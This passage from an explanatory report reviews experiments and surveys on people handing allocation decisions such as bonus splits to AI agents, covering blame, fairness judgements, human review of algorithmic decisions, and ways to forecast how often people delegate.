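In that experiment, participants who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to want a human to decide, but winning the coin toss made no difference. The high earners may have expected a person to recognise what they had achieved. If so, many of them were mistaken, because the human decision-makers divided all three kinds of token more equally than the algorithm did, and people with high earnings tended to keep more under the algorithm. A more careful calculation of self-interest does not seem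 to explain participants' choices either. Chugunova and Luhan counted how many of the fairness principles would have reduced each participant's tokens, and the count did not predict whether the participant chose the human or the algorithm.

The slider experiment may show the reverse pattern. Workers whose pot went to a human with full discretion positioned 19 sliders on average, compared with 28 among those who got the computer. Weaker workers may have hoped for mercy, or people may have worked less hard when they expected it. The evidence for either explanation is weak, because the averages include workers who had expressed no preference and whom the researchers assigned to a decider. Among workers who had paid for the human or the computer, the gap was smaller (20 against 27) and not statistically significant.

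Parents' views on tutoring fit self-interest even less well at first sight. Johnson and Zhang found that better-off and liberal parents preferred the algorithm, while conservative parents and those of lower socioeconomic status put more trust in the personal knowledge of parents and counsellors. Earlier research on US schools had found that better-off parents are more successful at getting what they ask for, so self-interest should lead them to favour a system that responds to parents' requests and poorer parents to favour an impersonal one.

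After parents were told of a way the algorithm was biased against disadvantaged students, most of those who had initially rated it fairer opposed using it. Opposition was strongest among parents with low incomes or less education, whose children stood to lose. Self-interest seems to clearly influence people when they know exactly how a decision-maker would harm them. Before that, they have to guess, and their guesses may depend more on general trust in institutions or science than on any estimate of what they would receive.

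Support for an algorithm may not mean that the people it affects most consent to its decisions. Better-off parents, who had less to lose from the algorithm's bias, were less likely to turn against it when they heard about the bias. A school could therefore keep majority support for a method that the most affected families reject.

### How much depends on the alternative and the question

None of the four explanations accounts for all the results. The experiments also differ in what participants compared the algorithm with and whether they chose or rated a decision-maker.

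| Decision | Alternative to the algorithm | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistributing earnings (Chugunova and Luhan) | Anonymous person with no stake | Chose, with real money | 64% of choices for the algorithm |
| Dividing slider earnings | Person free to change the rule | Chose, for a small fee | 55% human, 18% computer |
| Dividing slider earnings | Person who loses pay by changing it | Chose, for a small fee | 14% human, 19% computer |
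| Getting a job | Experienced manager | Chose, hypothetically | 77% human |
| Ordering a waiting list (Rolison and colleagues) | Hospital staff | Rated acceptability | Staff 3.95, program 2.93 |
| Allocating tutoring (Johnson and Zhang) | Counsellor, parents, rules or lottery | Rated fairness | Algorithm fairer |
| Ten mostly high-risk decisions (Kaiser and colleagues) | Human decision-maker | Chose, hypothetically | Strong majority for the human |

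Whether people were asked to choose a decision-maker or to rate one does not by itself explain the mixed results, since both choices and ratings sometimes favored the AI and sometimes the human. Within a single experiment, though, people can choose one decision-maker and rate the other higher, as Chugunova and Luhan's participants did. In the hiring experiment, people rated the AI as more impartial but chose the manager.

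The participants also rated different things. People asked whether it is acceptable for a computer program to decide about patients were judging the program alone, and could answer from their general feelings about machines in medicine. The parents were considering five ways of allocating tutoring, each with familiar faults, so the algorithm may have done well partly because the alternatives were weak.

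The alternative to the algorithm explains more. Algorithms did well against an anonymous stranger and a lottery, but badly against an experienced manager and hospital staff, who presumably know something about the job. There are exceptions in both directions. Parents on average rated the algorithm fairer than school counsellors, who are professionals, and workers in the slider experiment paid to have human deciders who had no expertise.

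Both exceptions make more sense in light of what the algorithm could do. The slider computer could not respond to anything, so even an untrained stranger looked useful by comparison. The school algorithm predicted which students would struggle. A school can later check such predictions, and many people readily accept that a computer might be good at making them. How much need should count against other reasons for giving a student tutoring is a question of values, but the survey mostly assumed that the students who needed help most should get it. The redistribution experiment left that kind of question open, so its majority for the algorithm is harder to attribute to trust in predictions.

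That majority may also have preferred the algorithm because it combined the opinions of several hundred people, while the alternative was one unknown person. Chugunova and Luhan think this unlikely, because participants who described themselves as more willing to take risks were no more likely to choose the human. But a general question about risk is a weak test of whether someone worries about getting an eccentric judge. A better test would add a third option, a person who has to follow the majority view in the survey. If participants liked this person as much as the algorithm, that would mean the survey attracted them rather than the machine.

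In every choice that involved real money, the human decider was also a stranger whom participants would never meet. But Anna, Ben and Carl know their manager and will have to keep working for her. Ben may expect her to remember the evenings he worked, or suspect she has always liked Anna better, and either belief could outweigh his opinion of AI.

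## How others judge and correct allocations handed to an AI

If the manager lets an agent divide the $900, other people can still affect how well that works out for her. A colleague can complain, her boss can overturn the split, and Ben can resent her for it. These reactions matter to her choice only where they differ from the ones she would get by dividing the money herself. Delegating pays if

time saved > (chance of reversal with the agent − chance of reversal without it) × cost of a reversal

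Suppose an employee saves $40 worth of time by letting an AI agent decide how to split something, and each reversal by her boss costs her $200 in extra work and embarrassment. If her boss overturns 10 percent of her own splits and 20 percent of the agent's, delegating adds $20 to her expected cost from reversals, so she still gains $20 on average. If he overturns 30 percent of the agent's, the gain disappears. If he overturns the agent's splits less often than hers, she has another reason to delegate. Expected blame can affect her choice in the same way, and people sometimes take it into account. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, dictators delegated to another person far more often when receivers could punish them.

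### Blame after a bad outcome

The early evidence on machines conflicts, even though two researchers contributed to both sets of results. In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) let people delegate a task that affected someone else and asked impartial observers to evaluate the decision. People hesitated to use a machine, and observers were fairly critical of those who did. Neither doubts about the machine's usefulness nor a lack of trust in it explained the pattern.

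Feier and colleagues asked the affected people instead. Each of their 149 participants solved ten visual logic puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's should count. One randomly chosen answer determined whether another participant got a bonus. Some could delegate to a person, and others to an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose bonus was at stake could then raise or cut the decider's pay by up to 40 units (€4), setting a separate amount for each possible case.

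| Result | Available delegate | Average reward if the decider used their own answers | Average reward if the decider delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Person | 20.28 | 20.94 |
| Correct answer | Machine | 23.78 | 27.00 |
| Wrong answer | Person | 7.29 | 8.26 |
| Wrong answer | Machine | 8.53 | 12.96 |

After a wrong answer, deciders were treated significantly better if the mistake was a machine's rather than their own (p = 0.041). Delegating to a person made no significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people evade punishment. However, even deciders whose choice had cost someone a bonus received a small reward on average.

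The comparison between the two delegates is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. After a wrong answer, delegating to the machine gained deciders 4.4 units, and delegating to a person gained them 1.0. A rough calculation from the reported p-values puts the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference at about −2 to 9 units, so machines may protect deciders no better than people do. Deciders who used the machine also got 3.2 units more after a correct answer. That difference was not significant either, but it is close enough to 4.4 to raise doubt about whether the machine's advantage depends much on the answer being wrong.

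Differences between the experiments could explain why Gogoll and Uhl's observers were harsher. An onlooker can object in principle to leaving someone's pay to a machine, while a person waiting for a bonus may care mainly about getting it. In Feier and colleagues' later experiment, a correct answer raised rewards by 13 to 15 units, at least three times as much as any choice of delegate did. The experiments also used different tasks. Gogoll and Uhl had used mathematics, but Feier and colleagues chose visual puzzles because people find it hard to believe that a machine will fail at mathematics.

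Deciders did not clearly take advantage of the protection that delegating to a machine offered. Of those who could delegate to a machine, 56 percent did, compared with 46 percent of those who could delegate to a person. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from 6 percentage points in favour of the person to 26 in favour of the machine. The number of mistakes deciders thought they had made was a much better predictor of delegation.

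### Who gets the blame in a team

When observers can't tell who made a mistake, they seem to hold a person more responsible if the person worked with an AI than with another human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy and colleagues described a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague. The team had falsified clients' financial information, and the story didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants rated the employee's share of the responsibility from 0 to 100. The average was about 65 when the teammate was an AI and about 51 when it was a colleague. The pattern was similar when the mistake was a harmless-sounding mix-up of file numbers (65 against 54), and in a later study about discriminatory lending (64 against 55).

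Participants also thought the employee had more freedom to act than the AI. The AI raised the employee's share by 12.2 points across the two kinds of mistake, and this perceived difference in freedom statistically accounted for 5.3 of those points. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI as confined to its assigned role, so they expect its human teammate to question it and step in.

A slider like this shows how people divide responsibility, but not how much they assign in total. If observers think software can bear only 35 percent of the responsibility, the other 65 must go to the employee, even if nobody is angrier with her than before. The employee also hadn't chosen to delegate anything, whereas the manager who hands over the $900 has, and observers might judge the manager separately for that choice.

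When people know who did what, they seem to blame whoever carried out the act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which either a human gave instructions and an AI did the hacking, or the reverse. When the hacker had a moderate degree of autonomy, participants blamed the hacker more than the instructor, whether the hacker was the human or the AI. Feier and colleagues' participants also knew exactly whose answer had failed. On this evidence, the manager is better protected from blame when everyone can see that the agent chose the amounts than when the split seems to come from a joint process that nobody can reconstruct.

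In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators spent their own money to punish people who had behaved selfishly after getting advice from an AI, from a human or from nobody. Evaluators considered selfish people more responsible if they had followed an AI than if they had followed a human, but punished them no differently. The content of the advice affected punishment more than its source did. Compared with selfish people who had received no advice, those who had been advised to be selfish were punished less, and those who had ignored advice to be generous were punished more. A founder who takes $6,000 of the bonus pool might therefore be treated more leniently if she can point to an AI that recommended it, but probably no more leniently than if a consultant had. People in the study made the final decision themselves, so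 the result may not apply when an AI agent sets the amounts.

Courts also can't collect damages from software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided fault among a victim, the company that deployed an AI system, its user and the AI itself, then divided it again without the AI. Suppose a juror first assigns 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. If the juror then holds the company responsible for its software, the company's share rises to 55 and the others stay the same. If the juror instead scales up the three remaining shares in proportion, the victim's share of fault rises to 12 percent, the company's to 47 and the user's to 41. One participant gave exactly those figures, explaining that the people and the company should share the AI's part. The victim then recovers less money, although nobody has learned anything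 new about what the victim did.

### What counts as an appropriate offer

People usually assign blame after something has gone wrong, but they also have views beforehand about how a machine should divide money. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) measured these views in two experiments with representative UK and US samples totaling 2,658 people.

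The researchers used a norm elicitation task developed by the economists Krupka and Weber. Participants rate each possible action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. One of their ratings, chosen at random, earns a bonus if it matches the most common answer in their group. In the UK experiment, the bonus was £0.50, on top of a fixed £0.75. Someone who has no objection to a machine's offer, but expects most people to object, is therefore more likely to earn the bonus by rating it inappropriate. The task measures what people believe others approve of, which is useful for predicting reactions but could also pick up disapproval that few people actually feel.

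In the UK experiment, participants rated all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game. Half read about a human dictator, and half about a person who had delegated the decision to a language model. In the US experiment, participants rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −1 to 1, with neighbouring answers 0.67 apart.

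| Amount for the other player, out of 10 | Change in approval of the division when a model makes it (dictator game) | Change in approval of rejecting the offer when a model makes it (ultimatum game) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.08 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17 |

In the dictator game, participants rated the equal split the most appropriate division whether a person or a model made it. But they rated eight of the 11 divisions, from £0 to £7, significantly less appropriate when a model made them. The changes are modest. A fall of 0.21 in the average rating is equivalent to about three in ten people choosing the next answer down.

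Niszczota and Antoniou emphasise that approval fell more for divisions that favoured the dictator than for those that favoured the recipient. But it fell about as far for the equal split as for any stingy offer, which is hard to explain as anger at a machine's selfish offer. People seem to object partly to the delegation itself. The manager could lose some approval by using an agent even if the agent chose the split that everyone considers fair.

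In the ultimatum game, participants thought it more appropriate overall to reject an offer from a model than one from a person, but the difference was significant only for generous offers of 6 or more. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people don't want a model to give away too much of its principal's money. That may explain why people dislike such offers, but not why they find it more appropriate to reject them, since rejection leaves the principal with nothing. People may instead feel that refusing a generous offer is ruder when it comes from a person than when it comes from a model.

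When a model acted for the responder, however, they judged its rejections about as appropriate as a person's, even though the researchers had expected people to object to a machine enforcing fairness. Ben might therefore attract less criticism for using an agent to turn down a poor bonus than the manager would for using one to set it.

These ratings don't always predict what people do. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected low offers more often, and generous offers less often, when the offers came from an AI. The ratings would suggest the opposite for generous offers. People in that experiment played repeatedly for themselves, and may have been unwilling to give up a good offer.

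### Playing against someone else's ChatGPT

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) observed behaviour in five games played for real money, including the ultimatum game, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. In the main experiment, with 2,905 people, ChatGPT could make a decision on behalf of one player, who kept the resulting earnings. The other player's choices therefore still affected a real person's earnings. This other player usually stated separately what they would do if a person had made the decision and if ChatGPT had.

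| Decision | When a person decides for the other side | When ChatGPT does |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Smallest offer accepted in the ultimatum game | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Trusted the other player with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Made the commonest choice when both had to pick the same planet | 69% | 60% |

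People treated the other player worse in every game when ChatGPT made that player's decision. Someone who lets ChatGPT respond to ultimatum offers can expect to receive about 6 percent less. Participants said the AI was less trustworthy and less cooperative than people, although it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

People seemed to be reacting to the fact that they were dealing with a machine, rather than punishing the other player for delegating. They were about equally considerate whether the player had chosen to use ChatGPT or the computer had imposed it at random, averaging 0.53 and 0.55 respectively on an index of prosocial behaviour. They also rated open delegation as fairly appropriate, at 2.48 on a scale from 0 to 4.

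Players delegated only slightly more often when the other player would not know (41 percent) than when the other player would (38 percent), even though this reaction gave them a reason to hide it. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), the rates varied widely by game. Players left 29 percent of ultimatum offers to ChatGPT when delegation was visible and 33 percent when it was hidden. The rates were 24 and 29 percent for decisions in the stag hunt, and 51 and 55 percent for decisions about whether to trust the other player. Some of this delegation may reflect convenience, because only players who decided for themselves had to write a short justification.

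Secrecy helped the delegators, because players who couldn't tell whether they faced a person or ChatGPT behaved as though they faced a person, even though they expected others to delegate. These players would also have had trouble finding out. When 647 other people tried to identify ChatGPT's decisions, they did better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56 percent of the time. Seeing written reasons for the decisions helped them in most games, because ChatGPT's reasons were more technical.

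Some players could personalise ChatGPT by answering seven either-or questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and selfishness or altruism. The delegation rate was 39 percent with personalisation and 40 percent without it, and the other players treated a personalised ChatGPT no better. Seven answers capture little of a person's values, and the model dated from early 2023, so a current agent that knows its user well could have a different effect. But personalising an agent mainly reassures the person it represents, and the other player has little reason to be comforted that it shares an unknown opponent's preferences.

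### Overruling an AI's division

Lower approval or smaller offers don't necessarily mean people will reverse what an agent has done. Paoli (2025) tested this directly in *Human Oversight and Aversion to AI Redistributive Decisions*. Pairs of workers completed a task, and one worker in each pair received an extra payment, either for performing better or by luck. A person or ChatGPT-4.1, knowing which it was, then decided whether to redistribute the money. A reviewer with no stake saw only the resulting division, such as 6 and 0 or 4 and 2, and whether a person or an AI had made it. The reviewer could accept the division, or pay a small fee to learn whether the extra payment came from merit or luck and then change it.

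Reviewers had to pay a fee to overrule an allocation, so their interventions measure disapproval better than questionnaire ratings, which cost nothing to give. They intervened 32.6 percent of the time overall. They were no more likely to overrule the AI than to overrule a person, and their beliefs about how the AI decided did not affect whether they intervened.

The planned sample of 300 reviewers, each judging eight divisions, was large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 5 percentage points, but could have missed a smaller one. The result is also harder to interpret because reviewers didn't know why the workers' earnings differed. Someone who sees a split of 6 and 0 may pay the fee out of curiosity, or accept an unfair division assuming that the better worker got the money. In August 2026 Paoli registered a second study, *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (2026),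 in which reviewers learn the source of the inequality before they choose. It has no published results yet.

Two experiments on moral judgements fit the finding that people have no general urge to overrule machines. In *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, participants read about an employee who refused to help a selfish co-worker, then saw a manager's judgement of the refusal. They accepted the judgement about equally whether the manager was a human or an AI. When a human and an AI disagreed, participants sided with the AI only if it approved of the refusal and the human condemned it, so the content of the judgement mattered more to them than whether it came from an AI.

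### Human review and perceived fairness

Organisations often respond to objections by having a person check the AI's decisions. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in US proposals for AI in government, from the White House's policy framework to state bills. Supporters hope that review will make decisions more acceptable and keep a person in control of them, but the evidence for the first effect is much better than for the second.

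Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to evaluate decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered an algorithm less fair than a human judge. This gap disappeared when a judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal. The researchers compared brief reviews with thorough ones, according to an earlier summary by the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025).

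A judge who studies the case and then consults the algorithm has only taken advice, but one who glances at the recommendation and signs it has effectively delegated the decision. Participants rated the two procedures about equally fair. Chen and colleagues warn that this encourages "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

Review closed the gap between human and robot courts completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In the earlier summary, Black participants also saw a smaller gap to begin with. If some of them had less confidence in human judges, adding a judge would reassure them less, though these results don't establish that.

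A token review could make delegating easier for the manager if a supervisor's signature takes two minutes and removes most of her colleagues' objections without changing any bonuses. But Chen and colleagues' participants were observers of court decisions, and Carl may want more than a signature when he asks why he got $100.

### Whether reviewers restore control

People with the authority to change an algorithm's decisions can make them less accurate. *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* reports three experiments in which 5,798 people each made 20 decisions about whether locals and immigrants should receive financial support. Reviewers did not reliably correct the algorithm's errors and sometimes added to them. Their political preferences affected which kinds of errors they made. Paying them for accuracy or giving them clearer instructions helped, but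 they still made more errors than the algorithm did on its own.

That can happen even if reviewers spot many of the algorithm's mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer who catches half of those removes 5 errors. If she also wrongly changes 10 percent of the 90 correct decisions, she adds 9, and the total rises from 10 to 14. To reduce the total, she would have to leave more than 94 percent of the correct decisions alone. That threshold rises as the agent becomes more accurate.

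Researchers could count errors in these experiments because they could check the decisions against a standard. Until the manager chooses a rule, there is no such standard for dividing the $900, and a reviewer who moves $100 from Ben to Anna is only replacing the agent's values with her own.

Reviewers can also let through the decisions that most need changing. Gaudeul, a researcher at the European Commission, and co-authors found that a discriminatory AI led its human overseers to discriminate more, while overseers overrode a fair AI's suggestions to suit their own discriminatory preferences. In *Training and Oversight of Algorithms in Social Decision-Making*, an experiment with 1,290 people and real money, algorithms with selfish default settings led people to make more selfish decisions. An agent that proposes a lopsided split may therefore change what its reviewer regards as reasonable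 before she starts checking the proposal.

Workload could make this worse. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* simulates a welfare office to examine how review turns into routine approval. In its account, reviewers see the algorithm's advice early, get a compressed version of the case and have too many cases to examine, so they keep their formal authority but stop judging cases independently. The reviewers were language models, so the simulation can show how this might happen but not how often it happens among human caseworkers.

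Nominal review may also shift blame onto the reviewer. Feier and colleagues mention Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The bank scenarios suggest that if nobody can tell whether the reviewer or the agent caused a bad decision, observers are likely to blame the reviewer more. Her signature would then make the allocation look fair at first and later leave her answerable for it, although she had no realistic chance of changing it.

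An organisation can test whether its reviewers have any control over an AI agent's allocations. For example, a manager who uses an agent to split bonuses could write down a rule, such as never giving the smallest bonus to the person who worked the most hours, and mix a few splits that break it with the agent's real ones. If her supervisor approves most of the planted splits, his review is a formality. She should also count how often he changes splits that follow the rule, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all the planted ones too.

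## How to forecast delegation rates

Each experiment on delegation tests one group of people, one decision and one AI system, so plotting the results by year doesn't show where delegation is heading. For example, across Hüholt and Szech's three studies, the share of people who left the charity decision to an AI rose and then fell, but each study drew its participants from a different population.

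The type of decision matters just as much. Within a single experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, players delegated decisions about trust to ChatGPT about twice as often as stag hunt decisions. The AI also changes from year to year. Those players could use ChatGPT as it was in early 2023, while participants in Maier and colleagues' study talked to ChatGPT-5.5.

To measure a trend in delegation, researchers would have to present the same decision to a new sample from the same population every year. They could offer half the participants the newest AI and the other half the original one. Changes in the first group would show the overall trend, and changes in the second would show how much of it comes from people rather than from better technology. Without such an experiment, forecasters have to combine weaker evidence, and it helps to first separate three kinds of delegation that grow for different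 reasons.

### Explicit, institutional and incidental delegation

Most experiments study explicit delegation by an individual. For example, a manager knows that she has to divide $900 among Anna, Ben and Carl, and she tells an agent to do it. This kind of delegation becomes more common when more people want an agent to decide, or when more of those who already want it get the chance to delegate.

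Institutional delegation happens when an organisation hands over a whole class of decisions. Suppose 40 of a company's 200 managers choose to let an agent divide their teams' bonuses. If the head of personnel then makes the agent part of the payroll system, it divides the bonuses of all 200 teams. This policy change increases the number of delegated decisions fivefold, even though nobody has consulted the employees and the other 160 managers may dislike the agent as much as before.

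Incidental delegation happens when someone gives an agent an ordinary task and the agent has to favor some people's interests over others'. For example, a manager might ask an agent to find a weekly meeting time. If the only free slots are 7:30 a.m., when Anna would have to leave home before six, and 5 p.m., when Ben collects his daughter, the agent has to inconvenience one of them. An agent that orders lunch within a budget may likewise leave out the person whose diet costs more. The manager doesn't realize that she has delegated these decisions along with the scheduling and shopping.

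A rough count of these decisions is:

incidental decisions = tasks given to agents × share involving a conflict of interests × share in which the instructions leave the conflict open × share the agent settles without asking

An office might give AI agents 1,000 tasks a month. If 10 percent of the tasks involve a conflict, the instructions leave 60 percent of those conflicts unresolved, and the agents settle half of the unresolved ones themselves, then the agents make 30 such decisions a month. With 3,000 tasks they would make 90, even if everyone's opinion of AI stayed the same. These percentages are invented, and an organisation would have to estimate its own from a sample of its agents' work.

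The way people use AI suggests that their instructions often leave decisions open. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. Most users gave it vague, high-level goals, and in 41 percent of conversations they asked for the whole result at once. Users were more precise when the stakes were higher, but only by about a fifth on the researchers' scale. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 programming sessions, where people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Decisions about how to do a task are mostly technical in programming, but in scheduling they can include whose evening to interrupt.

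### A base rate from real conversations

The best available base rate for explicit delegation comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. They examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that users were losing touch with reality or with their own values. A language model rated each conversation, so the researchers did not have to read private messages. Two of the ratings concern delegation: whether users left moral judgements to Claude, and whether they left it value-laden actions, such as what to write to a partner. Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, gives the rates for each level of severity:

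| What users handed over | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value-laden actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

At the mild level, users take advice: they ask for an opinion but keep the authority to decide. At the moderate level, they regularly treat Claude as the judge of right and wrong, or leave some significant decisions to it. At the severe level, they do this systematically or in many areas of life. The moderate and severe levels together make up about 0.5 percent of conversations for judgements and 0.9 percent for actions. These two figures overlap to an unknown extent, so adding them would count some conversations twice.

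The 0.9 percent rate for actions is less exact than the sample size suggests. In a check, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but an error of one level matters here because the line between advice and delegation falls between "mild" and "moderate". If one in ten of the conversations rated mild were really moderate, the rate would rise to 1.1 percent. An initial filter also discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

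A more basic problem is that the figure counts cases where the user still takes the final step, such as asking Claude for a break-up message and sending it unchanged. Most of these users were also deciding about their own lives rather than dividing something among other people. And because the data come from a chatbot, they exclude agents that book, buy or pay on a user's behalf. The figure is useful mainly as a baseline for later measurements.

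Other counts suggest that explicit delegation of allocation decisions is still rare. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), about 6 percent of conversations from March and April 2026 were requests for guidance on what the user should do. Of those, 12 percent concerned relationships, or about 0.7 percent of all conversations. Users disputed Claude's answer in 21 percent of the relationship conversations, which suggests that many wanted advice but did not intend to simply follow it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compared how people use Claude and ChatGPT at work, found that they rarely used either to direct other people, negotiate with them or coordinate their work. This gives little reason to think that many managers were already asking chatbots to divide bonuses.

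Shao and colleagues found that 56 percent of the conversations they could assess involved work that affected outsiders, was hard to undo or had a large financial, legal or similar impact, which seems to point the other way. But a contract can have serious consequences without requiring anyone to trade off people's interests, and users usually stayed in charge. The AI did the work with little or no human input in only 18.2 percent of conversations, most often for tasks like making slides and converting files. The researchers also tested the categories only lightly, refining each one on 10 public conversations until the model's labels matched their own. Anthropic (2026) says that some questions that worked on the public data gave misleading categories when outside researchers applied them to Claude conversations.

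Figures for general AI use can only set an upper limit on how many people delegate value-laden decisions. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* reports that 16 percent of people had used AI that acts on their behalf in the previous six months. At most 16 percent could therefore have explicitly delegated such a decision to an agent of this kind in that period, and the true share is probably far lower, since many will have used it only for routine tasks. The limit doesn't apply to institutional delegation, because an employer's agent can set the pay of someone who has never used AI.

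### Is the rate rising?

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The increase also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain all of it.

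The rise may still be misleading. People who rate conversations are unusual, and the mix of raters can change. If newer models make fewer basic mistakes, for example, users will send fewer complaints about bad code, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of those rated. Users may also have become more open about their problems. Sharma and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations, so the rise is a reason to include growth in a forecast but a poor guide to how much.

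Comparing published percentages can suggest a trend that doesn't exist. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 2.9 percent of Claude conversations were "affective", meaning that people sought emotional or personal support. The 6 percent figure for guidance in 2026 includes questions about careers and money, so the two figures don't show that the rate doubled.

Repeated surveys are more comparable. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a March survey of 1,132 US adults, 23 percent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions. A year later, YouGov's *AI* (2026) found the same percentage, while the share of people using AI at least weekly had risen from 28 to 37 percent. Samples of this size could miss a change in trust of about 5 points in either direction, but trust clearly rose less than use.

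In July 2026, YouGov reported that only 11 percent trusted AI to make ethical decisions and 73 percent did not. Earlier surveys offered four levels of trust, while the July result is a simple split, so the change may not reflect a collapse in trust. Other surveys show feelings about AI getting worse. Gallup (2026) found that 47 percent of US adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36 percent a year earlier. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. It also reports that people were fairly comfortable with AI having a role as long as it didn't make the final decision.

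Survey answers look more favourable to AI when the question names an unpopular alternative. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37 percent of respondents in global surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes the results as consistent over three rounds between March and August 2025, but six months is too short to establish a trend.

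### What could raise or lower the rate

After finding a base rate, a forecaster can adjust it for changes that seem likely. Multiplying the odds is safer than adding percentage points. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 0.9 percent to 1.8 percent and a rate of 30 percent to 46 percent, and it can never produce a rate above 100 percent. The forecaster should also avoid counting one change twice. If agents become cheaper and people use them more as a result, the adjustments for lower cost and stronger habit largely overlap.

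The effort of delegating probably matters most for small decisions. A manager won't spend 20 minutes explaining a $900 bonus pool to an agent once a year, but she may press a button that is already in the payroll software. Better AI performance would also raise delegation rates if people noticed it, but so far they don't expect much improvement. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 10 percent thought AI was better than professionals at complex ethical decisions, and 13 percent thought it would be in ten years. For choosing job candidates, the figures were 12 and 17 percent.

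Habit may not lead people to confide in chatbots. Carrigan (2026), in *Regular Claude users are slightly less likely to have personal conversations with it*, quotes Anthropic data showing that people who had used Claude for at least six months had 10 percent fewer personal conversations. This goes against his earlier argument that people who use a chatbot for practical tasks gradually start to confide in it. But the data compare different people, and those who signed up early may always have been more interested in work. Following the same users over time would be a better test.

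The charity experiment showed that people who find a choice difficult delegate it more often, but this raises the overall rate only if difficult choices become more common or agents become available for them. The rate may also have a limit. In the model in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people with unusual preferences are less likely to delegate, because an AI's choice is further from what they want. If people with typical preferences delegate first, each further increase must come from people whom the AI suits less well. This effect could be weaker if agents learn their users' preferences, or if users mistakenly believe that the AI shares their preferences.

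Visible failures can reduce delegation, though the best evidence comes from forecasting tasks, where people can see that an algorithm was wrong. A bad bonus split is harder to recognise as a failure, so delegation may fall only after a scandal, such as the discovery that an agent consistently underpays one group. Some people will keep making decisions themselves because they value doing so as part of their job or relationships. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who worried that AI would make life less fulfilling wanted to delegate slightly less.

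Rutgers found that 76 percent of Americans wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants. Disclosure may have little effect on how often individuals delegate, since players in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment delegated only slightly less when others could see that they had. It could affect institutions more, because employees can't object to an agent they don't know about.

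### Legal limits

The European Union's AI Act puts some legal limits on institutional delegation. It classes some systems as high-risk, including many that employers use to hire people, evaluate their work or decide on promotion and dismissal. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and override their output, and organisations that use them must assign oversight to someone with the competence and authority to do it. An agent that evaluated Anna, Ben and Carl's work to set their bonuses would probably count as high-risk.

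These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force that July and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment, and from August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law regulates. EU data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

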